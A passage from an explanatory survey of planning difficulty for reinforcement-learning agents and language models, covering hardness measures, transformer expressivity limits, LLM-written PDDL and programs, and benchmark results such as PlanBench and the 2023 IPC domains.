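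Conserva and Rauber also built Colosseum, a software package and benchmark whose environments vary in two of the hardness measures. They tested five learning algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and found that the algorithms performed worse in harder environments. They also tested four agents on versions of the environments where such a table can't be used, and concluded that the measures still apply. But the environments are artificial, and those in the main comparison have fewer than a thousand states.

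### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measure how much control an agent's policy gives it over its reward. They generate neural networks with random parameters Θ, run each many times without training, and record the total reward *R* of each run. Policy information capacity is the mutual information between the two:

*I*(*R*; Θ) = *H*(*R*) − the average of *H*(*R* | Θ = θ) over the random policies θ

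The entropy *H* measures unpredictability in bits. If half the policies always win and half always lose, the capacity is 1 bit, because the policy determines the result. If a coin flip decides every result, the rewards vary just as much, but the capacity is zero. The capacity is about 0.00002 bits for the 20-digit lock, where about one fixed sequence in a million wins. A high capacity therefore indicates an easy task.

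This measure treats control over bad results as being as useful as control over good ones, so Furuta and colleagues propose a second version, policy-optimal information capacity. It replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable for whether a run was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp((*r* − *r*max)/η), where *r* is the run's reward, *r*max is the highest possible reward, and η controls how quickly the probability falls as the reward drops.

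They tested both on 12 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. For each task, they ran 56,000 random policies 1,000 times each. They took the average score of a varied collection of learning algorithms as the task's true difficulty. The optimal version correlated with these scores at 0.81, while the variance of the rewards, a simpler alternative, correlated at 0.37. The result is promising but imprecise, because with only 12 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.94.

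Furuta and colleagues also scored the tasks by how well random search does on them. These scores correlated at only 0.14 with those of the learning algorithms, so tasks that are easy for one method of finding a policy can be hard for another. The original version of the capacity predicted the random-search scores better than it predicted the learning algorithms' scores. Both versions also depend on which random policies the evaluator starts with and may become inaccurate as training moves the agent away from those policies.

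### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) provide the strongest evidence that a calculated difficulty can predict learning, in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They assembled 155 deterministic environments, including 67 based on Atari games, and listed every state of each, up to tens of millions. They then trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment.

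Their measure comes from a simple algorithm that chooses one action at a time. It tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this *m* times per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward and moves on to the next step. With *A* actions and episodes of *T* steps, the total number of steps is

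*T* · *A*^*k* · *m* · *T* = *T*² · *A*^(*k* + log_*A* *m*)

The effective horizon is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A* *m* for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is roughly how many steps the agent has to plan ahead before random play is good enough to judge the remaining steps.

For the 20-digit lock, the effective horizon is about 20, because random play almost never opens it. If the lock instead showed how many digits were right after each complete attempt, a correct first digit would raise the average score of random attempts by one. The agent could then use random play to tell which first digit is better, even though feedback comes only at the end of an attempt. About 20 attempts per option would give an even chance of finding the whole code, so the effective horizon would be only about 5.

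In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead if it knows the exact average reward that random play earns after each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other ways of predicting how many training steps an algorithm needs. The rank correlations below cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. The error is the typical factor by which the prediction was off, and the last column shows how often the measure correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

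| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Success predicted, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Steps ahead that an agent must plan, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
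| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

The effective horizon predicted each algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time did (PPO's and DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77). Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, because those are the shares of environments they solved. The effective horizon correctly predicted whether DQN would succeed in 86% of environments, a smaller improvement over this baseline than for PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the cut-off for predicting success that worked best on these same environments.

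They then tested whether the measure could predict the effect of changing the rewards to give the agent more guidance. For PPO, the predicted and actual changes in training time had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the measure that ignores later rewards. For DQN, the measure that ignores later rewards predicted better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35.

The effective horizon can also account for what an agent already knows. An evaluator can replace random play with the agent's existing policy, which gives the same environment a lower value for an agent that already tends to move towards the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments and found that the measure accurately predicted the change in training time.

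The effective horizon is impractical for measuring a new task, however, because calculating it requires a complete list of states, which is already enough to compute an optimal policy. The evidence for it is also limited to environments without random outcomes. It leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one, which is a serious omission for agents built on language models.

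## What a language model can compute before it answers

Most language models are transformers, neural networks whose computation is regular enough for complexity theorists to analyse. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every token's list by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens (attention), then processing the result. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token.

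A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether the task has three blocks or 300. The longer task only gives it more positions to process in parallel.

### One forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or the majority of its inputs. A transformer that answers in a single pass can decide only problems in TC⁰. This is because a few layers of gates can imitate each layer of the transformer, including the averages that attention computes, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input.

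This result assumes that the model stores each value using a number of bits proportional to log *n* for an input of *n* tokens. For example, recording a position in a text of a million tokens takes 20 bits. If the number of bits is fixed, the limit drops to circuits without majority gates.

TC⁰ lies within P, and theorists expect it to be smaller, though nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, under similar assumptions, a single pass can't decide, for inputs of every size, whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another. This is the easiest form of plan existence, in which every state is listed. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, a single pass also can't always tell whether a delete-relaxed task is solvable, because this amounts to testing Horn formulas (lists of rules such as "if these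 facts hold, so does that one"), which is P-complete. It therefore can't always compute the additive heuristic.

### How deep a network each domain needs

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) calculated how large a network must be to choose the next action in particular domains. They studied relational neural networks, a class in which they include transformers. Such a network stores a list of numbers for each object, and possibly for each pair or larger group of objects. Its breadth is the size of the largest group, and its depth is the number of layers.

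Their networks imitate a backward search from the goal. To clear block B when A is on top of it, the search makes A clear, frees the hand, and then unstacks A. While freeing the hand, it must avoid covering A again. The regression width, *k*, is the largest number of achieved facts that the search must protect at once, which is 1 here. If each fact mentions at most β objects, a network of breadth (*k* + 1)β is enough, with depth proportional to the length of the shortest plan. For Blocksworld, a breadth of 4 is enough for any number of blocks. A task with regression width *k* also has width at most *k* + 1 in Lipovetzky and Geffner's sense.

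These are the results for tasks with a single goal fact:

| Domain | Regression width | Does the depth grow with the number of objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0 | no |
| Logistics, Rovers, Elevator | 0 | yes |
| Blocksworld | 1 | yes |
| Sokoban | no fixed limit | yes |

The constructions show what size of network is enough, but a smaller one might also work. Mao and colleagues tested this by training networks on a version of Logistics with fewer than ten cities. A network with three layers solved every task with ten cities, but only 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network that used more layers on larger maps, up to 11 for 50 cities, solved all the tasks. Logistics is an easy domain, but following a longer route takes more rounds of computation.

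In Blocksworld, the three-layer network always cleared the chosen block, because moving clear blocks to the table at random eventually works. But too little depth made its plans longer. With 50 blocks, it took 15.7 actions on average, compared with 3.5 for the network that could add layers.

### Writing down intermediate steps

Writing intermediate steps before answering, known as chain of thought, gives a model more rounds of computation because each new token becomes input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

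In the other direction, an ordinary program can imitate a transformer that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more in roughly (*n* + *t*)² steps, since each new token may draw on all the earlier ones. Together with the results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, this gives the following limits:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
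| proportional to log *n* | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to *n* | everything solvable in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | everything a Turing machine can decide |

The imitation of a Turing machine assumes numbers with logarithmically many bits, attention that averages only over the best-matching positions, and small changes to the standard architecture. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use a model closer to real ones, with ordinary attention and numbers rounded to 16 bits. This is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens, but the model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

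A transformer that could solve a problem in principle may not learn to do so. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes evidence that transformers need written steps even for multiplication and for telling whether a string has an even number of 1s, although both problems are in TC⁰.

### What this means for hard domains

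Suppose a model could solve every Sokoban level by writing at most *n*^*c* tokens, where *n* is the length of the level's description and *c* is fixed. A program could simulate the model in roughly *n*^(2*c*) steps, which is polynomial. Since Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, P would equal PSPACE. The same holds if the model writes a plan instead of "yes" or "no", because the program can check the plan in polynomial time. *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on reasoning with limited memory, draws the same conclusion for any model that computes each token in polynomial time, which includes other practical architectures as well as the transformer.

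The same argument applies to NP-complete domains such as FreeCell unless P = NP.

Developers could also train a larger model for larger tasks. With a separate network for each input length, transformers can solve any problem in the class P/poly in polynomially many steps, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when given a hint that depends only on the input's length. The barrier for Sokoban then relies on the assumption that P/poly does not contain PSPACE, which most theorists also believe.

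Easy domains have no such barrier. For example, there is a transformer that can solve every Blocksworld task with polynomially many tokens by writing out the steps for taking the towers apart and rebuilding them.

### Why the bounds don't predict failure at a given size

Like other complexity results, the argument about Sokoban doesn't give a size at which failures begin. A model could solve every published Sokoban level, or fail at Blocksworld with ten blocks, without contradicting it.

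Real models have a fixed context window, the amount of text they can use at once. *Position* (2026), a paper on how systems manage this window, shows that a model with fixed precision has only constant memory if it summarises its text whenever the window fills. But any physical computer also has finite memory, and this constant is enormous. A window of a million tokens, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, can have 10^5,000,000 different contents.

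Summaries help because many long computations need little memory. *PENCIL* deletes finished reasoning, so the context window only has to be large enough to hold the computation's memory. If the window grows polynomially with the size of the problem, a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, though it may have to write exponentially many tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a backtracking search. One model summarised its progress at regular intervals and trained only on puzzles whose search took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each required one to nine million tokens. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens often failed on the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, while using more precise numbers had almost no effect. In this case, a model could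 therefore manage very long reasoning as long as it never had to use much of it at once.

### Learning to check a plan

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a formal model of training, that a transformer that learns to check short plans can also check longer ones if the domain is well-formed. In a well-formed domain, every action changes every fact listed in its effects. The transformer can then tell whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan has made it true and false, and attention is well suited to counting.

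In STRIPS domains that are not well-formed, an action may add a fact that is already true, so counting fails. The model has to find the last action that affected the fact, and Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some domains this ability should not extend to longer plans. The standard Blocksworld actions are well-formed. The binary counter is well-formed only if a switch must be off before the agent can turn it on.

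Researchers trained small transformers to check plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. One domain was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. The model did no better than chance when each light had one action whose effects depended on the current state, but it checked the longer plans perfectly when each combination of lit and unlit neighbours had its own action.

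The difficulty seems to lie in learning, since *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) constructs a transformer that can check whether every action in a STRIPS sequence is applicable.

### Plans, descriptions and programs

A language model doesn't have to write the plan itself. It can write a PDDL task for a conventional planner, or a program that solves every task in the domain. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, propose another option, a program that generates the PDDL task. The amount of text the model has to write grows very differently:

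| What the model writes | Blocksworld, *m* blocks | Binary counter, *n* switches | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plan | up to about 4*m* actions | 2^*n* − 1 actions | nothing |
| a PDDL task | up to about 4*m* names and facts | *n* action descriptions | a planner |
| a program that generates the PDDL task | about the same for any *m*, if the blocks follow a pattern | about the same for any *n* | the program, then a planner |
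| a program for the whole domain | the same for any *m* | the same for any *n* | the program |

In Blocksworld, a plan and a PDDL task are about equally long, but models are much better at writing the PDDL task. Jiang and colleagues tested three models on tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, none wrote valid plans for more than 20% of the tasks, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct PDDL for every task up to 100 blocks. Each action in a plan depends on all the earlier ones, while each fact in the PDDL task comes from one sentence of the description. An older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote correct PDDL for only 30% of the 100-block tasks, but for all of them when it received the description one sentence at a time.

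A correct description still has to be turned into a plan. The planner ran out of time on the larger tasks, so Jiang and colleagues compared the models' PDDL with a reference version instead.

The length of the PDDL becomes a problem when a huge task has a short description, such as "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack". In Childsnack tasks with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote correct PDDL 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. With 1,000 children, neither could finish. In the main tests, which had up to 100 children, blocks, floors or locations, the best models always succeeded when they wrote a program to generate the PDDL. On the larger Childsnack and Elevators tasks, DeepSeek used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens when it wrote the PDDL directly as when it wrote a program.

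### One program for a whole domain

*Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes how a language model can write one program to solve tasks across a whole domain. The model summarises the domain, proposes a strategy that needs no search, turns it into Python, and corrects the code until it solves a set of training tasks. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), generating such programs with GPT-4o cost an average of $1.82 per domain, and the programs solved new tasks in about half a second each.

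In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that solved tasks with several hundred objects. The models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names in the PDDL. Debnath and colleagues found the opposite when a model wrote plans directly, so the effect of names may depend on what the model writes. Passing a test set doesn't show that a program solves every task in the domain, and *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims for programs that come with a proof that they do.

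The limit on reasoning steps does not apply in the same way when the model writes a program, because a short program can run for a very long time. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a scoring function for each of ten domains. An agent that kept moving to lower-scoring states had to always reach the goal, which is the condition Dold and Helmert's river measure is based on. Whenever a function failed on a training task, they showed the model the state where the failure occurred. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain.

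An agent that simply followed these scores solved an average of 623 of 900 larger test tasks, with five minutes for each. A standard search guided by FF's heuristic solved 298. In 2,700 test runs, the agent got stuck only once and ran out of time in all its other failures. In Sokoban, it never got stuck but solved only 30 of the 90 levels. Unless P = PSPACE, no program can be fast on every Sokoban level, so even if following a score always leads to a solution, the score must sometimes take very long to compute or the path must sometimes be very long.

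## Frontier language models on standard planning benchmarks

Researchers have to test how large a planning task a language model can handle when it writes the plan itself, because theory doesn't provide the answer. Early results were very poor, but in recent tests the best models have matched or beaten conventional planners.

### PlanBench and the case against language models

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) became the standard early test. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans take 2 to 16 actions. A five-block task has only 866 reachable states, so breadth-first search solves it almost instantly. The benchmark describes each task in ordinary English, translates the model's answer back into formal actions, and checks the plan with a program. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34% of the tasks. It did better on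 some of the benchmark's other tests, such as judging whether a given plan works (59%).

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one Blocksworld task each, and 39 found a valid plan. When they replaced the names in the tasks with misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "hand empty" became "harmony", GPT-4 solved only one task out of 600. They concluded that its successes came from matching patterns in familiar text, because reasoning should not depend on names. However, the human participants saw only the ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how much people rely on them.

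Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the study, became the best-known defender of the view that language models can't plan. The study divides planning into two parts. The first is knowing what actions are available and what they do, which models can learn from text. The second is ordering those actions so that none spoils another, which takes a kind of search that, in his view, language models can't do. Many apparent successes, such as wedding plans, need only the first part because nobody checks whether the steps fit together. Kambhampati and colleagues titled a 2024 position paper "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks".

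In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it and reports any errors. The 2023 study tried this on tasks that GPT-4 had failed. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks, but only 5 of 50 in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

The picture changed with reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview a week after its release. This table gives the number of tasks solved out of 600, without an example from the same domain in the prompt:

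| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (a planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The model did much worse on 110 larger tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, and solved only 24% of them. Given 100 of the small tasks altered to be impossible, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full but invalid plan for 54. It cost $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer.

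### 360 new tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new tasks in each, generated using the competition's own size ranges. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand actions. Because the tasks are new, a model can't have memorised their solutions.

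Each model received the task in PDDL, with a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no access to tools. A validation program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three planners with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to choose weak planners for the comparison.

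The next table gives each system's coverage, the number of tasks for which it produced a valid plan. In the last column, random strings replace the names of all actions, predicates and objects, which does not affect the planners.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
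| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for tasks of this kind. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training on problems that require reasoning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) provides some evidence for this from an older model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its success rate on 40 solvable tasks from 57.5% to 77.5%.

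The evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than the planners is weaker. Gemini solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a lead of three percentage points that could be chance, since each task was attempted only once. The planners also have different strengths. Running all three on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. Planners are also still improving. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen et al., 2026) ran past competition entries on modern computers and found steady progress over 28 years.

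The models also use far more computation than the planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. The comparison covers only satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

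### What happens without meaningful names

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its 65,536-token limit.

Random strings don't completely hide a familiar domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the rules for pushing objects around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success depended on recalling known domains, it should have lost more tasks in the second group, but it lost seven in each:

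| Model | Four recognised domains, ordinary names → random strings | Four unrecognised domains, ordinary names → random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

The other two models lost a much larger share of their successes in the domains that Gemini recognised. This may be because these domains are more common in training data, and meaningful names help a model recall how to solve them. Another possible reason is that some of them, especially Sokoban, require more search and leave less capacity for keeping track of strange names. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

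Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks, when random strings replaced ordinary names.

Some names may be harder for a model to handle than random strings. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Zhu, 2026) describes a language model that invents vocabularies designed to make other models fail. These vocabularies could cut planning performance by more than 70%, even for strong reasoning models. The models reasoned much worse but still showed some understanding of the domain.

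### PlanBench today, and newer models

PlanBench is now too easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four of PlanBench's task sets, two of which disguise the names used in the problems. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 99% on all four without a planner.

In the same tests, GPT-5.4 scored only 7% to 49% without a planner. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%, so the low scores may have more to do with how the researchers ran or graded GPT-5.4 than with its abilities. They graded the answers with GPT-5-mini instead of a validation program. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times this way, the scores on these task sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points.

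The test method can also change which domains look hard. Without a planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5% on Childsnack in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 of the 45 Childsnack tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different tasks, prompts and grading methods.

The view that language models plan badly persists, although the models it was based on have been superseded. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues wrote that language models perform poorly on classical planning, but their renaming experiment used a model from 2024.

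The newest model in Corrêa and colleagues' results is Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with newer models on visual puzzles, in which the model sees an image, chooses an action and sees the result. The five planning puzzles include rotating pipes until they all connect and moving plugs until no ropes cross. Each model played 1,500 episodes.

| Model | Planning episodes solved |
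|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% |

This suggests that newer models plan considerably better, though some of the gain may come from seeing the images more accurately. It doesn't show how many of the 360 PDDL tasks the newer models would solve.

### Scores beside proven complexity

If a domain's complexity class predicted how well language models do, the models should score highest in domains where planning takes polynomial time. This table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain four systems solved, along with the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists. The plan lengths are for the longest plans LAMA found, and shorter plans may exist for the same tasks.

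| Domain | Is there a plan? | Largest task | Longest LAMA plan | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | in P | 474 spanners | 21 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Childsnack | in P | 284 children | 252 | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Miconic | in P | 470 passengers | 1,438 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Blocksworld | in P | 477 blocks | 1,194 | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Transport | in P (no fuel limit) | 49 vehicles | 212 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
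| Floortile | not classified | 899 tiles | 62 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Rovers | in P | 29 rovers | 1,194 | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | PSPACE-complete | 78 boxes | 860 | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Sokoban, the only domain here known to be PSPACE-complete. But the model solved only one more task in Rovers, where a simple program can always find a plan. Its scores in the six domains known to be in P range from 16 to 45, so complexity class explains little of the variation.

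The scores also depend on the problem sizes the competition's organisers chose for each domain. If they had stopped at 50 blocks instead of nearly 500, Blocksworld would probably look easier. A score of 34 in Blocksworld and 16 in Rovers therefore doesn't prove that Rovers is harder for the model in general.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks avoids this problem. All three planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini. In Spanner, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved only 15.

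When the eight domains are ranked by each system's score, the language models' rankings are much closer to one another than to those of most of the planners. The rank correlations between Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are all between 0.88 and 0.98. Gemini's ranking has a correlation of 0.69 with DecStar's, 0.29 with Scorpion Maidu's and −0.17 with LAMA's. The difficulty of a domain depends on the method of solving it, even among conventional planners, since LAMA's and DecStar's rankings have a correlation of only 0.45. These correlations are rough because there are only eight domains.

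### Possible explanations

Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the models do especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Spanner, an agent that picks up every spanner on its way down the corridor can't fail, and a model can infer this from the rules. LAMA relies partly on the delete relaxation, in which one spanner can tighten every nut, so its estimates don't favor picking up more. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple strategy of putting every block on the table before building the towers.

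But Miconic is just as repetitive, since the lift can fetch and deliver passengers one at a time. Gemini still failed on a fifth of these tasks, so a simple solution pattern doesn't guarantee success.

Plan length could explain the Miconic failures. A model that got one action in a thousand wrong would complete a 20-action plan 98% of the time, but a 1,000-action plan only 37% of the time. However, GPT-5 did produce a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions.

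Plan length doesn't explain well why Gemini solved more tasks in some domains than in others. LAMA's longest plans in Blocksworld and Rovers have the same length, yet Gemini solved twice as many tasks in Blocksworld. Floortile plans appear short, but Gemini solved fewer tasks there than in Miconic. The table gives plan lengths only for tasks that LAMA solved, so the longest plans in Spanner and Floortile may be much longer than those in the table.

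The length of the task description may also matter, because a model has to find the relevant facts in it each time it chooses an action. The number of objects does not predict this length well. The start state of a Blocksworld task with 100 blocks needs at most 201 facts. The usual Miconic description states which floor is higher for every pair of floors, so 100 floors alone require 4,950 facts. A Rovers description lists the pairs of places that each rover can travel between, which can make the text long even with few rovers.

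The models may also be scoring lower where they have trouble finding routes. In Sokoban, Rovers, Floortile and Transport, the agent has to move around a map that the task describes as a list of connections. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both had their four lowest scores in these domains. In Miconic the lift can go straight to any destination, as can the trays in Childsnack, and Spanner has only one route to walk. Trouble with routes would be consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that small networks need more layers to follow longer routes. But it is easy to find a pattern in eight scores after seeing them, and GPT-5 is a partial exception because it scored higher in Transport than in Blocksworld.

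More than one of these explanations could be right. In the statistical model that led Huang and colleagues to distinguish two planning abilities, the probability of a correct answer is a product:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its demand into a probability. If the two probabilities are 90% and 30%, the model succeeds only 27% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A version that let one ability make up for the other was hardly better than assuming a single ability.

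A similar split could explain why Gemini and LAMA rank the domains differently. However, Huang and colleagues tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared types of question rather than domains, so their result may not apply to these scores. In the 360 tasks, plan length, text length and the need to find routes all change together from one domain to the next, so separating their effects requires puzzles that change only one at a time.

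## Puzzles made harder one parameter at a time

To study what makes planning hard for a language model, researchers can keep a puzzle's rules fixed and change one parameter, such as the number of pieces. But a larger puzzle usually has a longer plan, a longer description and more ways to go wrong, so changing one parameter can change several kinds of difficulty at once.

### Four puzzles and a reported collapse

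The best-known study of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | What the agent does | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | moves *n* disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line by sliding and jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
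| River Crossing | ferries *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | 11 crossings for three pairs in a two-person boat |
| Blocks World | rearranges *n* blocks, with room for only three stacks | roughly proportional to *n* |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (both January 2025). Each made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving skills for planning.

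Accuracy fell as plans got longer within each puzzle, but plan length was a poor predictor of accuracy across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing task, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them. They therefore advise against using their results to compare one puzzle with another.

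### Long plans from a short program

A few lines of Python print the whole Tower of Hanoi solution for any number of disks:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print("move disk", n, "from", start, "to", end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, end)
```

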